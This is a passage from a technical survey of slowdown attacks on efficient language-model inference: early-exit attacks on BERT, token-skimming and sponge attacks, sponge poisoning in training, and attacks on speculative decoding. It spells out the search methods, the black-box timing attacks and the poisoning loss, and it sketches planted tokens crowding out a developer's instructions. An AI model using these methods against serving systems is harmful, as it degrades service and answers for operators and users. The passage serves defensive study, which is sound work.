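SAME used eight test sets from GLUE, a benchmark of English classification tasks, while WAFFLE used seven and SlowBERT used two. The table compares them on SST-2, a set of film reviews that all three used. ALBERT is a variant of BERT with far fewer weights. The layer counts for SAME are calculated from its published speed-ups, and those for WAFFLE are approximate conversions from efficacy.

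| Attack | Model and exit rule | Layers, ordinary text | Layers, attacked text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAME | BERT, entropy | 5.0 | 10.9 | 90% → 64% |
| SAME | BERT, patience | 7.2 | 11.4 | 91% → 64% |
| SlowBERT | ALBERT, confidence of 0.9 | 1.9 | 9.0 | 90% → 64% |
| SlowBERT | ALBERT, patience of 5 | 6.4 | 10.9 | 92% → 64% |
| WAFFLE | ALBERT, patience of 6 | about 8 | about 11.5 | 93% → 50% |

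SlowBERT's amplification factor on the confidence rule is 4.7, the largest of the five (the abstract gives 4.57). The model in that test normally stopped before the second layer, so the attack could add many more layers. When the same researchers attacked a BERT model that already averaged nine layers on another task, it ran all 12, a factor of only 1.3.

Chen and colleagues report that SAME removes about 80 percent of the efficiency gain on average, with losses of 75 percent for entropy models and 82 to 85 percent for patience models. They define the gain as the speed-up above 1. For the entropy model in the first row, the attack cut the speed-up from 2.40 to 1.10, a 93 percent loss of the gain. Measured in layers, early exits saved 7 of 12 layers before the attack and 1.1 after it, a loss of 84 percent.

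It is less clear how much the exit rule matters. Coalson and colleagues conclude that more complex rules are more vulnerable. The most vulnerable rule they tested was PastFuture, which combines the answers of past exits with a guess at the later exits' answers. Its efficacy on a reasoning task called MNLI fell from 0.50 to 0.05. Their comparison is hard to interpret, though, because the simplest rule ran on BERT and the other two on ALBERT, and PastFuture also had the largest saving to lose. Chen and colleagues found entropy and patience about equally vulnerable, and one of their comparisons kept BERT fixed, which makes it a fairer test.

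### Did the attacks make the text harder?

None of the three text attacks tries to preserve the model's answer, and accuracy fell by a quarter or more in every row of the table. An operator who checks accuracy on labelled samples would notice the drop. Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker can lower accuracy much further without reducing the slowdown. A version of SAME that also rewards wrong answers cut the entropy model's accuracy on film reviews to 24 percent, while the model used the same number of layers.

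The loss of accuracy also raises doubt about what these experiments measured. Gu and colleagues exclude naturally hard questions from their definition of amplification, but some of the altered texts may simply be hard. Coalson and colleagues examined 100 of their most effective texts and found that 84 contained a verb that did not agree with its subject, while 31 had a changed name. The share of words changed was unrelated to the delay. In one of their tasks, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, so an error in verb agreement can change the right answer. SlowBERT's altered film reviews had an average similarity to the originals of 0.63 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 means identical, so some of them had probably lost part of their meaning.

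SAME provides better evidence that easy text can be changed to need more computation while staying easy for a person to read. Its misspelled text kept an average similarity of 0.96 to the original, yet the misspellings removed most of the computation saved by stopping early. In one example, it misspelled the "but" between two halves of a review. A human reader barely notices the change, but the model's lower layers apparently relied on that word to identify which half expressed the verdict.

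### What an attacker needs to know

SlowBERT's timing-based attack did almost as well as the version with full access, reaching 8.8 layers compared with 9.0 in the third row of the table. It needed an average of 72 queries per text. However, all the experiments ran on one machine with a consumer graphics card, and a remote attacker would have to deal with network delays and other people's requests.

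Texts prepared on a similar model had mixed results against the target. Coalson and colleagues' texts kept about half of their effect when the two models differed only in their random starting point. Texts they prepared on BERT had almost no effect on ALBERT with the same exit rule, lowering efficacy on one task only from 0.22 to 0.21. Chen and colleagues had more success going from ALBERT to BERT, where their texts removed 17 to 30 percent of the gain under the patience rule.

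For attackers with no model similar to the target, Coalson and colleagues tried a low-effort but weak attack that puts a single common word in front of every film review. The best of 1,000 random words cut efficacy by 9 percent, and repeating it three times cut it by 18 percent.

### Adversarial training and cleaning the input

The usual defence against adversarial inputs is *adversarial training*, in which developers attack the model while training it and teach it the right answers to the attacked texts. Hong and colleagues found that this gave image models limited protection. The published results for text seem to contradict one another.

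Coalson and colleagues retrained PABEE models on two tasks, attacking a fifth of the texts in each batch. With patience left at 6, the retrained models had an efficacy of 0.04 on ordinary text, which is what a 12-layer model scores when every text goes through all 12 layers. WAFFLE could not slow them further, but they no longer saved any computation. The researchers then lowered patience to 2 to encourage earlier exits. Three of the four models still had an efficacy of 0.13 or less. The fourth rose to 0.65, but its accuracy was 53 percent on a task with two possible answers, little better than guessing.

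Chen and colleagues got a milder result by resetting the exit threshold after retraining, so that each model was as fast on ordinary text as it had been before. Across four combinations of model and task, the speed-up without the defence averaged 2.25 on ordinary text and 1.18 under attack. Training on texts from an older attack on accuracy raised the speed-up under attack to 1.58, and training on SAME's own texts raised it to 1.78. Most of the improvement from SAME's texts came from one combination, which recovered from 1.32 to 3.20, while the other three reached only 1.22 to 1.36. The comparison omits the retrained models' accuracy, which may have fallen in exchange for their speed.

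In a later study, *Understanding, Uncovering, and Mitigating the Causes of Inference Slowdown for Language Models* (2024), Varma, Numanoglu and colleagues present what they call the first approach for mitigating slowdown, a faster form of adversarial training. According to Gu and colleagues, it brought the average exit layer of an attacked multi-exit BERT from 11.49 back down to between 6.1 and 6.4, but lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 8 to 18 points.

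This is compatible with Coalson and colleagues' findings, because the two studies must have used different exit settings. A model with a patience of 6 cannot stop before layer 7, however it is trained, so the main WAFFLE experiment could not have produced an average exit layer of 6.1 to 6.4. Coalson's retrained models also mostly kept their accuracy on ordinary text but no longer stopped early, while Varma's still stopped early but lost accuracy. Chen's experiment suggests that part of this difference depends on whether the threshold is readjusted after retraining. If retraining makes every exit less confident, the old threshold will prevent both easy and hard texts from exiting early, even when the exits can still distinguish between them.

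The studies show that developers can recover some speed under attack, but not that the gain is worth the lost accuracy. A loss of 8 to 18 points is large compared with the limit Chen and colleagues used, who set their thresholds so that early exit reduced performance by no more than 2 or 4 percent. A defended model that averages six layers should also be compared with a plain six-layer model, which has no exits to attack. The exit layer alone can be misleading, since a model that is confidently wrong also stops early. A fair test of a defence would report speed and accuracy together, on both ordinary and attacked text.

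Coalson and colleagues had more success with cleaning the input. They asked ChatGPT to fix 50 attacked texts from each of two tasks, then ran the corrected texts through a PastFuture model. On MNLI, the average exit fell from layer 11.5 to 7.5 and accuracy rose from 54 to 66 percent. On a task about duplicate questions, the average exit fell from layer 9.6 to 7.1 and accuracy rose from 56 to 80 percent. The grammar checker Grammarly barely changed the exit layer on either task.

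This makes little sense as a defence of efficiency. ChatGPT uses far more computation to rewrite a sentence than BERT uses to run all 12 of its layers, so cleaning every input would use much more than the early exits save. The experiment is more useful as a diagnosis, because it suggests that broken language caused much of the delay. A small corrector that needs little computation might remove some of that delay. But the model still scored 20 points lower on the cleaned MNLI texts than the 86 percent it reached on the full set of ordinary ones, so ChatGPT couldn't repair all the damage. The researchers also didn't test an attacker who expects the cleaning and chooses changes that survive it.

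### From BERT to models that write

These results do not carry over directly to generative models. Gu and colleagues' September 2026 catalogue of attacks still lists mainly the three 2023 attacks and the study by Varma and colleagues as work devoted to early exit in language models. Rathnasuriya and Yang's attack on a LLaMA model comes closest to testing an adaptive generative model.

The basic weakness should remain because the prompt still influences the model's confidence at each exit, but several things change the size of the effect.

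BERT makes one exit decision per text, and the attacker writes that text. A generative model makes a new exit decision for every token of its answer, which the attacker influences only indirectly. Many of those tokens complete a stock phrase or a name, and it may be hard to lower the model's confidence in them. Delaying one exit in BERT doubles the compute for a request, but an attack on a generative model would have to delay hundreds of exits to have the same effect.

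Checking an exit also takes more computation in a generative model than in BERT, because the model has to score its whole vocabulary instead of two or three answers. In Kaplan's example, this scoring takes as much computation as five layers, so exits after each of the lower 27 layers of a 28-layer model would add the equivalent of 135 layers of computation for a token that used none of them. Designers therefore have to use few exits or find a check that takes less computation.

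Suppose such a model has one exit, after layer 14, and scores the full vocabulary there. A plain model uses 28 + 5 = 33 units per token. A token that leaves early uses 14 + 5 = 19, and one that fails the check uses 38. On Kaplan's arithmetic problems, where 96 percent of tokens could leave early, the average would be about 20 units, so an attack could raise it by a factor of at most 1.9. On the explanations in Chinese, where only 8 percent could leave early, the average would be about 36 units even without an attacker, which is more than the plain model uses.

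Batching reduces both the compute saved by early exit and the exposure to attacks on that saving. Hong and colleagues ran their experiments on one input at a time. In a large batch, letting tokens exit independently saves very little, so an attack has little to remove. Serving systems such as DREX recover the speed-up, which also restores the exposure. Some systems instead use early exit to draft tokens that the full model then checks, and an attack on those would have to work differently.

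Better training may also help. On film reviews, SAME removed about half of the gain from stopping early for RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text, compared with 93 percent for BERT. But RoBERTa lost nearly all of its gain on the grammar task, and it is very different from a modern generative model.

Layer skipping, the other way to vary depth, puts a small gate before each layer and runs the layer only if the gate's output is above a threshold. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues describe attacks on image models that push these outputs above their thresholds, so every layer runs. In text generation, *Dynamic layer selection in decoder-only transformers* reports that a trained model tolerates skipped layers much better than early exit, but that a token's internal state is a poor guide to which layers it can skip. A gate that can't identify easy tokens saves little compute,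 so an attacker gains little by forcing every layer to run.

The same paper found it more promising to set the amount of computation once for a whole sequence. This would make generation more like the BERT experiments, with one decision per request. An attacker who caused the model to choose too much computation would then increase the computation used for every token in the answer.

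## Skipping unimportant tokens and zero activations

Token dropping, or *token skimming*, runs every layer, unlike early exit, but gives the upper layers fewer tokens to process. A model that classifies film reviews may need little more than the word "good" in its upper layers, once the lower layers have identified what it refers to. A finer-grained method skips individual multiplications where one number is zero. With either method, the input affects how much work the system can skip.

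### How token skimming works

In Transkimmer, a design from 2022, each layer has a small predictor network that takes a token's vector at that layer and outputs 1 to keep the token or 0 to drop it. LTP instead drops any token whose attention value is below a threshold learned in training, and TR-BERT trains a separate component by trial and error to choose which tokens to keep.

The *remaining token ratio* measures how much of the text is left to process, averaged over the layers:

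*R* = (1/*L*) Σ<sub>*l*</sub> *m*<sub>*l*</sub> / *n*

where *L* is the number of layers, *n* is the number of tokens in the text and *m*<sub>*l*</sub> is the number that layer *l* processes. Suppose a 12-layer model reads a ten-token review. It processes all ten tokens in the first three layers, five in the next four and two in the last five. That makes 30 + 20 + 10 = 60 token steps out of a possible 120, so the ratio is 0.5.

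On short texts, the ratio is a good guide to the number of operations, because a layer does most of its arithmetic on one token at a time. Only attention compares tokens with one another, and these comparisons make up about 1 percent of BERT's arithmetic on a 50-token text. Their number grows with the square of the number of tokens, so they make up a larger share on long texts.

The ratio also limits how much extra computation an attacker can cause. For a text of fixed length, an attacker can at most make the model keep every token, which raises the ratio to 1. If ordinary texts have a ratio of 0.5, the amplification factor cannot exceed about 2, plus a little for running the predictors.

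### The No-Skim attack

The four researchers behind SlowBERT, the timing-based attack on early exit, also built the main attack on skimming. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *No-Skim*, search for small changes to a text that raise its remaining token ratio. The search changes one word per round, for up to five rounds, and each round has three steps:

1. Rank the words by how strongly each one affects the ratio.
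2. Generate a set of replacements for the top-ranked word.
3. Run the model on every replacement and keep the one that gives the highest ratio.

The method for these steps depends on the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker ranks words by the gradient of the ratio with respect to each word's embedding. The attacker then uses the same gradient to shortlist replacements from the whole vocabulary, and discards those whose meaning is too far from the original. Alternatively, the attacker imitates typos by inserting a random letter or digit at each possible place in the word.

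A grey-box attacker sees only the ratio, as if the service reported its speed-up with each answer. The attacker deletes each word in turn, ranks the words by how much each deletion changes the ratio, and then tries introducing typos.

A black-box attacker cannot see the model or the ratio and has to rely on response time. Response time alone is a poor substitute for the ratio, because a long text with few remaining tokens can take longer than a short text with many. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide the response time by the number of tokens in the text. On film reviews, this time per token rose almost linearly with the ratio.

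The attacker also has to guess how the model splits text into tokens, so the researchers counted tokens with a public tokenizer from the BERT family. Only their tests on RoBERTa, which has a different tokenizer, checked whether a mismatched one would work. It worked, and the timing attack matched the grey-box attack almost exactly on both RoBERTa tasks, with ratios of 0.679 and 0.682 on one of them.

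### Checking the 145 percent claim

Zhang and colleagues tested Transkimmer with BERT and RoBERTa on SST-2, a set of film reviews, and MRPC, in which the model judges whether two news sentences mean the same thing. The table shows the strongest attack on each combination of model and task after five words were changed.

| Model and task | Ratio, ordinary text | Ratio, attacked text | Increase | Accuracy |
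|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 0.458 | 0.674 | 47% | 90% → 75% |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 0.343 | 0.488 | 42% | 93% → 70% |
| BERT, sentence pairs | 0.557 | 0.743 | 33% | 85% → 39% |
| RoBERTa, sentence pairs | 0.514 | 0.754 | 47% | 84% → 63% |

According to the paper's abstract, the attack increases computation by over 145 percent, but the largest increase in its results is 47 percent. Computation apparently rose *to* about 145 percent of its ordinary level. An increase *by* 145 percent would have been impossible in three of the four combinations, because it would require a ratio above 1. In their survey, Gu and colleagues report a two- to threefold rise in operations, which does not fit the results either. Even if the model had kept every token, operations could have doubled in only two of the combinations.

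The ratio may understate the extra work because it is relative to the number of tokens in the attacked text, and a misspelling can turn a one-token word into several tokens. If a 25-token review grew to 30 tokens, the work would rise by another 20 percent without changing the ratio. Zhang and colleagues do not report token counts, time or energy for the attacked texts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

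No-Skim reports that its attacks changed models' outputs enough to lower accuracy, in one case by a lot. On sentence pairs, the strongest attack cut BERT's accuracy from 85.3 to 38.7 percent. That is worse than guessing between the two possible answers, so many of the changes reversed the model's answer.

Smaller changes to the input damage the output less and still have much of the effect. One typing mistake per film review raised BERT's ratio by 30 percent and lowered its accuracy by only 1.5 points. On sentence pairs, replacing one word raised RoBERTa's ratio by 22 percent and left its accuracy at 83.6 percent. These results are better evidence of an efficiency attack than the headline figure.

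The attack undid less of the saving than the attacks on early exit did. Across the four combinations, changing five words removed between 22 and 49 percent of the saving in tokens. On BERT and film reviews it removed 40 percent, while SAME, which could change at most a tenth of the words, removed 84 percent of the saving in layers. One likely reason is that Transkimmer decides separately on every token at every layer, so one misspelling may affect only a few decisions, whereas an attack on early exit only has to keep a single text from exiting early.

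Attackers have come closer to forcing maximum computation with images, where they can adjust every pixel. Gu and colleagues describe DeSparsify, which makes image models with a similar token-dropping step keep all their tokens. It raised the number of operations by 44 to 100 percent without changing the model's prediction. SlowFormer uses a patch to push such models towards their maximum computation. The same patch works on any image and can cover as little as 2 percent of it.

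Producing an attacked text also takes far more computation than processing it. The No-Skim search ran the model many times and took 14 to 61 seconds to change five words, so an attacker would have to reuse the text to gain anything.

### Keeping a fixed number of tokens

Skimming can also drop the same share of tokens from every text. In PoWER-BERT and the Length-Adaptive Transformer, developers set the remaining token ratio during training, and the text affects only which tokens are kept. The acceleration is therefore fixed, and No-Skim could not raise the ratio.

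A fixed token budget fits individual texts less well than an adaptive one. Suppose three texts of equal length need 20, 40 and 90 percent of their tokens. A fixed budget of 50 percent processes more tokens than the first two need and drops tokens that the third needs. An adaptive model could do the same total amount of work and keep all the tokens each text needs. Zhang and colleagues say that fixed schemes generalise badly because texts vary in this way.

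*Top-k sparse attention*, which DeepSeek uses in some of its large language models, sets a fixed limit on how many earlier tokens full attention reads. For each new token, a lightweight scoring step rates the earlier tokens, and full attention reads only the *k* with the highest scores. With a *k* of 2,000, it reads 2,000 tokens whether the context holds 10,000 or 100,000. The scoring step still goes through the whole context, so its work grows with the length of the text, but the choice of wording cannot increase it.

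Prompt compression shortens a prompt before the main model processes it, and KV-cache eviction deletes stored keys and values to free memory. If the operator sets the final size for either method, an attacker cannot increase energy or compute use by changing the prompt's wording. If a threshold on an importance score determines how much to keep, as in LTP, an attacker can try to push more tokens above it.

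A fixed budget still lets an attacker degrade the answer, because tokens compete for a limited number of places. Suppose an application inserts a planted document into a prompt, and the document contains 3,000 tokens with very high scores. If only 2,000 places are available, these tokens could crowd out the user's question or the developer's instructions. In NIST's terms, the attack would violate integrity but not availability, and monitoring compute use would not reveal it because the amount of computation would stay the same.

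This follows from the design, but it would be harder to carry out than the example suggests. The model makes a new selection for every token it writes, and in many layers, so the planted text would have to score highly repeatedly. The attack could also indirectly increase energy and compute use, because a model that has lost its instructions may write a longer answer, or the user may have to ask again.

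### Why zeros can save work

Each neuron in a neural network outputs a number called its activation. Many networks compute it with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Activation sparsity* is the share of activations that are zero, and *density* is the share that are not. The next layer multiplies each activation by weights, so a zero activation always gives a product of zero. Hardware that detects zero activations can skip the multiplication and sometimes the memory access too.

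The number of zero activations depends on the input, and so does the energy saved by skipping them. An attacker can raise energy use by finding an input that produces fewer zeros, but never above what the same network would use with no skipping.

Ordinary graphics chips seldom save anything on scattered zeros, because they get their speed from processing large blocks of numbers in lockstep. A single zero does not shorten the operation, since the rest of the block still needs processing, and checking every number would take time. Gu and colleagues note that standard software for these chips generally does not skip zeros in arbitrary places.

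Nvidia's A100 chip exploits one regular pattern, in which two of every four weights are zero. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (Müller and Quiring, 2024) mentions this as a way of speeding up pruned networks. Those zeros are fixed in the weights, so an attacker cannot remove them by changing the input. Zero activations matter mainly on specialised chips that check for them, including some designs for phones, and in software written to exploit them.

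Some networks also have few zeros to skip. In *The SkipSponge Attack*, te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024) replaced ReLU with a variant that lets small negative numbers through. Simulated energy use rose almost to the maximum, even without an attack. Zero-skipping saves such a network almost no energy, so an attack that removes zeros can add little.

### Sponge examples

*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced inputs designed to use as much energy and time as possible. The paper found that an input can do this by reducing activation sparsity, or by increasing the amount of material the model has to process even when the number of characters stays the same.

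The second mechanism appears in how a model splits text into tokens. Common English tokenizers split the rare 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" into four tokens. With one letter mistyped, it becomes seven. A 16-character string that alternates letters and slashes can become 16 tokens. Such text also tends to make a translation model write a longer answer, and these longer answers were a major cause of the largest increases.

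Because text does not change smoothly, the researchers used a genetic algorithm, a search loosely modelled on evolution:

1. Start with a pool of 1,000 random texts.
2. Measure how much energy or time each one takes.
3. Keep the most costly tenth as parents.
4. Join the left part of one parent to the right part of another, change some words at random, and repeat.

The white-box version's score was an energy estimate based on the operations the model performed, while the black-box version used measured time or energy. Neither score rewarded a correct or unchanged answer. The search therefore did not require the predicted class to stay the same, although *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026) describes the 2020 attack as preserving it.

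The effect of sponge examples varied widely between tasks. On two sentence-classification tasks with the shortest inputs, they raised a graphics chip's energy use by only 11 or 12 percent. On a task about what a pronoun refers to, which had longer inputs, energy use rose 27-fold. Translation into German and Russian took 26 to 31 times as much energy, while translation into French took about four times as much. The often-quoted "30×" describes the worst translation results, and the models tested are much smaller and older than current language models.

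Random strings were a surprisingly good attack on some tasks. On the pronoun task, they raised energy use 13.5-fold without any search, half of what the best sponge examples achieved. On translation into German, they raised it by only 36 to 55 percent, so most of the sponge examples' effect there came from the search.

Sponge examples were much less effective on models they were not made for. Texts that Shumailov and colleagues prepared on one German translation model raised that model's energy use 41-fold on a GPU, but raised the energy use of three other translation models 1.75- to 2.8-fold. That is still a considerable increase for an attacker who knows nothing about the target.

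### The test on a commercial translator

The researchers also attacked Microsoft Azure's translation service, using only its response time as a score. They fixed every input at 50 characters and ran the genetic algorithm four times, each with a pool of 500 texts and 50 rounds. Every run found texts that took seconds to translate. The slowest took about 6 seconds, or 6,000 times the 1-millisecond average for ordinary text. Some of the translations were thousands of characters long.

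The 6-second reply is more informative than the slowdown factor, because the 1-millisecond average used to calculate that factor is remarkably fast for a translation. On the researchers' graphics chip, four translation models took between 53 and 253 milliseconds on ordinary sentences. The service may have been returning stored answers to common sentences, or it may have had much faster hardware. If the service took 60 milliseconds to compute an ordinary translation, a 6-second reply would be a 100-fold slowdown, which would still be a serious problem for the host.

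Shumailov and colleagues suspected that the service stored recent answers, because texts that had been slow to process were often fast when sent again. If so, repeating one sponge example would achieve little, and the attacker would need a steady supply of new ones. The whole project used about 200,000 queries. They also suggest that Azure's energy use rose by a factor in the thousands, but they inferred this from the response time because they could not measure the energy.

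The researchers reported the weakness to Microsoft before publication. The experiment is good evidence that a short input could trigger seconds of work on a real service in 2020. It provides little evidence about activation sparsity, because nobody outside Microsoft knew what hardware or model was running, and the very long translations are enough to explain the delay.

### Did the image results hold up?

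The effect of sparsity is easier to isolate in image classifiers, because they process every image at the same size and produce one answer. Shumailov and colleagues attacked seven of them on a simulated chip that skips zeros, and energy use rose by 1 to 3 percent. The differences were too small to observe reliably on a real graphics chip.

This is partly because the possible increase was limited. On ordinary photographs, the simulated chip saved 13 to 29 percent of the energy by skipping zeros, so even an input that produced no zeros could have raised energy use by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.41, depending on the model. The attacks raised it by much less.

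Later attempts to repeat the work had mixed results. Te Lintelo and colleagues say that they could not reproduce the results of *Sponge Examples* and that the complete code was not public. They do not specify which results failed or by how much. Müller and Quiring wrote their own versions of the two image attacks and got densities that differed from the originals by an average of 0.04 and 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacks changed density by only 0.03 to 0.08, so the match is only rough. Both attacks still raised density on all seven models, so they do seem to reduce sparsity slightly.

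Müller and Quiring also found the cause. Most of the attack images were nearly flat areas of colour. The early layers of an image model detect edges and textures, so a flat image produces values clustered tightly around zero. A standard rescaling step then tends to shift these values slightly upwards. Because the values are so close together, nearly all become positive, and ReLU leaves them unchanged. A varied image produces a wide spread of values, many of which stay negative, and ReLU sets those to zero.

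Almost uniform images make the elaborate search unnecessary. On ResNet-18, ordinary photographs had an activation density of 0.59, and the two published attacks reached 0.67 after between 23 minutes and more than two hours per image. Almost uniform images reached 0.71 and take no time to generate. Ordinary photographs with large plain areas, such as sky or water, did about as well as the attacks on this model.

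On other hardware, zeros can save much more energy, and an attack can have a much larger effect. Neurons in a *spiking neural network* send each other brief pulses, and the network uses almost no energy where there is no pulse. Raptis and Stratigopoulos attacked three such networks and increased the number of operations by 1.5 to 2.6 times, while at least 98 percent of the predictions stayed the same. Their search was too slow to run on every input from a live sensor, but a single fixed pattern that worked on all inputs took about a minute to compute and raised operations by 9 to 24 percent. The networks classified gestures, spoken digits and handwritten digits, so the results have little direct relevance to language models.

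### Building the waste into the model

An attacker who takes part in training can remove the zeros permanently. In *sponge poisoning*, which Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, the attacker changes what some training steps optimise. Instead of minimising only the model's error, these steps minimise

error − *λ* Σ *a*² / (*a*² + *σ*)

where *a* is an activation, the sum runs over all of them, *σ* is a very small number and *λ* sets the strength of the attack. Each term is close to 1 if the activation differs clearly from zero and is exactly 0 if it is zero, so the sum roughly counts the non-zero activations. Training then favours models that are accurate and have few zeros.

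The attack worked when the attacker controlled only 5 to 15 percent of the training updates. In the worst case, an image model's energy use on a simulated zero-skipping chip rose by 57 percent, which removed nearly all of the chip's saving. Accuracy on that task rose slightly, so a customer who tested only accuracy would have found nothing wrong. When te Lintelo and colleagues ran the published code on one of the same pairs of model and image dataset, they measured a 33 percent increase in energy use, close to the original 29 percent, but accuracy fell from 91 to 86 percent.

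SkipSponge modifies a model that has already been trained. It raises the constants that a layer adds before ReLU, so that more values end up above zero, and undoes any change that lowers accuracy too far. It needs less than 1 percent of the training data but has a smaller effect, increasing energy use by 1.4 to 13.1 percent. Both methods have so far been tested mainly on small image models in simulation.

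### Skipping neurons in a large language model

Some serving systems for large language models exploit zeros at a coarser level, which suits ordinary hardware better. If a neuron's activation is zero, the software can skip the whole group of weights that the activation would have multiplied. This reduces both arithmetic and memory traffic, which is the usual bottleneck in decoding.

*SparSEEty* (2026) describes a privacy attack on systems that skip neurons. The attacker watches which parts of memory the software reads and reconstructs the user's tokens from the pattern.

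An attacker trying to make such a system less efficient would look for text that activates more neurons than usual. The most work this could add depends on how many neurons are normally active. If ordinary text activates 10 percent of them, an attack could increase the work in that part of the model at most tenfold, and the work for the whole request by less.

Batching would shrink both the saving and the exposure to attack, as it does for early exit. The chip has to fetch a neuron's weights if any request in the batch needs them. If each of 16 requests activated a random 10 percent of the neurons, the batch would need 1 − 0.9<sup>16</sup>, or about 81 percent, of the weights. Real requests have more active neurons in common than random ones, so the true figure would be lower. But on a busy server, ordinary traffic may already eliminate much of the saving an attacker would target.

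## Guessing several tokens ahead: speculative decoding

Early exit and token skimming risk a worse answer in return for speed, but standard speculative decoding leaves the probability of every possible answer unchanged. Its speed depends on how many of the drafter's guesses the target model accepts. In 2026 three research groups showed that text in the prompt can make the guesses fail, which removes some or all of the speedup. The groups disagree about whether this also makes the answers worse.

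### The draft-and-verify cycle

*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) introduced the method, which Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues developed independently in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023). The method relies on two observations. Even in difficult text, a much smaller model can predict some tokens, such as the end of a stock phrase. And a large model takes about as long to score a short run of tokens as to produce one, because either way the chip spends most of its time fetching weights.

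Each cycle has four steps:

1. The drafter proposes a few tokens, say five.
2. The target model processes all five in one forward pass, which gives its own probabilities at every position.
3. The software goes through the five in order. At the first one that fails, it discards that token and all the later ones.
4. The target's probabilities supply one more token, either a replacement for the failed one or a sixth if all five passed.

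Every cycle therefore produces at least one token. The *mean accepted length* is the average number of tokens produced per forward pass of the target model, including the one the target supplies. With five drafted tokens per cycle, it lies between 1 and 6.

The test in step 3 depends on how the software picks tokens. In greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, a guess passes if it is the target's own first choice. In sampling, the software picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, and it accepts a drafted token *v* with probability

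min(1, *p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*))

where *p* is the target's probability for the token and *q* is the drafter's. If the token fails, the software draws a replacement from the tokens that the drafter underrated, in proportion to *p* − *q*. The table works through an invented case with three possible tokens.

| Token | Drafter *q* | Target *p* | Chance of passing | Drafted and accepted | Drawn as replacement | Total |
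|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2/3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| dog | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| fox | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The totals match the target's probabilities exactly, and this holds for any *p* and *q*. A token comes from the draft with probability min(*p*, *q*) and as a replacement with probability max(0, *p* − *q*), and these add up to *p*.

Adding up the "drafted and accepted" column gives the average chance that a guess passes, here 0.8. In general it is

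Σ min(*p*, *q*) = 1 − TV(*p*, *q*)

where TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the models agree completely and 1 if they never consider the same token.

The proof holds for any drafter, even one that guesses at random. But it doesn't limit the number of rejections, so the method doesn't guarantee speed. A useless drafter would waste a lot of time without changing the output.

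The guarantee also has small gaps in practice. Hardware rounding can change which token the model selects. In tests on the serving engine vLLM without speculative decoding, Liu and colleagues found that the same prompts produced answers averaging 737 tokens when the server ran them singly and 674 in batches of 32. Two popular designs, Medusa and Hydra, use a looser test when sampling, which accepts any token to which the target model assigns enough probability. More drafted tokens are accepted as a result, but the guarantee no longer holds.

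### How rejections eat the saving

Suppose that each drafted token passes with the same probability *α*, that the drafter proposes *γ* tokens per cycle, and that drafting one token takes a share *c* of the time of a target pass. The speed-up over plain decoding is then

(1 − *α*<sup>*γ*+1</sup>) / [(1 − *α*)(1 + *γc*)]

Here (1 − *α*<sup>*γ*+1</sup>) / (1 − *α*) is the mean accepted length, and 1 + *γc* is the duration of a cycle measured in target passes. With five drafted tokens, each taking 5 percent as long as a target pass, a cycle lasts 1.25 target passes.

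| Acceptance *α* | Mean accepted length | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.69 | 3.75 |
| 0.8 | 3.69 | 2.95 |
| 0.6 | 2.38 | 1.91 |
| 0.4 | 1.66 | 1.33 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

An acceptance rate of 0.8 is typical, as *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. An attacker who lowers acceptance from 0.8 to 0.4 cuts the speed-up from 2.95 to 1.33, and below 0.2 the host would do better to switch speculation off. If every guess fails, decoding takes 1.25 times as long as plain decoding, so the amplification factor cannot exceed 3.69 in this example.

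The first drops in acceptance rate reduce the speed-up most. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the speed-up by 0.8, while a fall from 0.4 to 0.3 lowers it by about 0.2, because a rejection early in a long run also discards the good guesses after it.

The slower the drafter is relative to the target, the higher acceptance must be for speculation to save time. Liu and colleagues found that one pass of the drafter took about 12.5 percent as long as a target pass when a 1-billion-weight model drafted for Llama-3-70B, but an estimated 37.5 percent when a 0.6-billion-weight model drafted for Qwen3-8B. Both drafted three tokens at a time. By the formula, speculation starts to lose time when acceptance falls below about 0.28 for Llama-3-70B and about 0.58 for Qwen3-8B. Ordinary acceptance on school mathematics was 0.75 for Llama-3-70B and 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, so acceptance can fall much less for Qwen3-8B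 before speculation slows it down.

### Three attacks on acceptance

All three groups search for a suffix using the same gradient method as attacks on early exit. They differ in the score they maximise, where they place the suffix, and which drafter they attack.

**Mistletoe** (Sun, Dai and colleagues, May 2026) came first. It builds a new 20-token suffix for every prompt. The suffix's score is the average of −log *p* over the drafted tokens, which is high when the target assigns the drafter's guesses low probability. A limit on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another, is meant to keep the target's answers close to what they were.

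These two aims conflict because a good drafter guesses tokens that the target model is likely to produce, and making those tokens less likely tends to change the answer. Sun and colleagues therefore take the gradient that would cause rejections and remove the component that would change the answer. They use the rest to shortlist new tokens, and discard any candidate suffix that exceeds the KL limit.

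They tested five drafting methods on Vicuna, an open chat model from 2023, in versions with 7 and 13 billion weights. Averaged over the methods, the mean accepted length fell by 27 to 29 percent on chat, code and mathematics, and the speed-up fell by about half.

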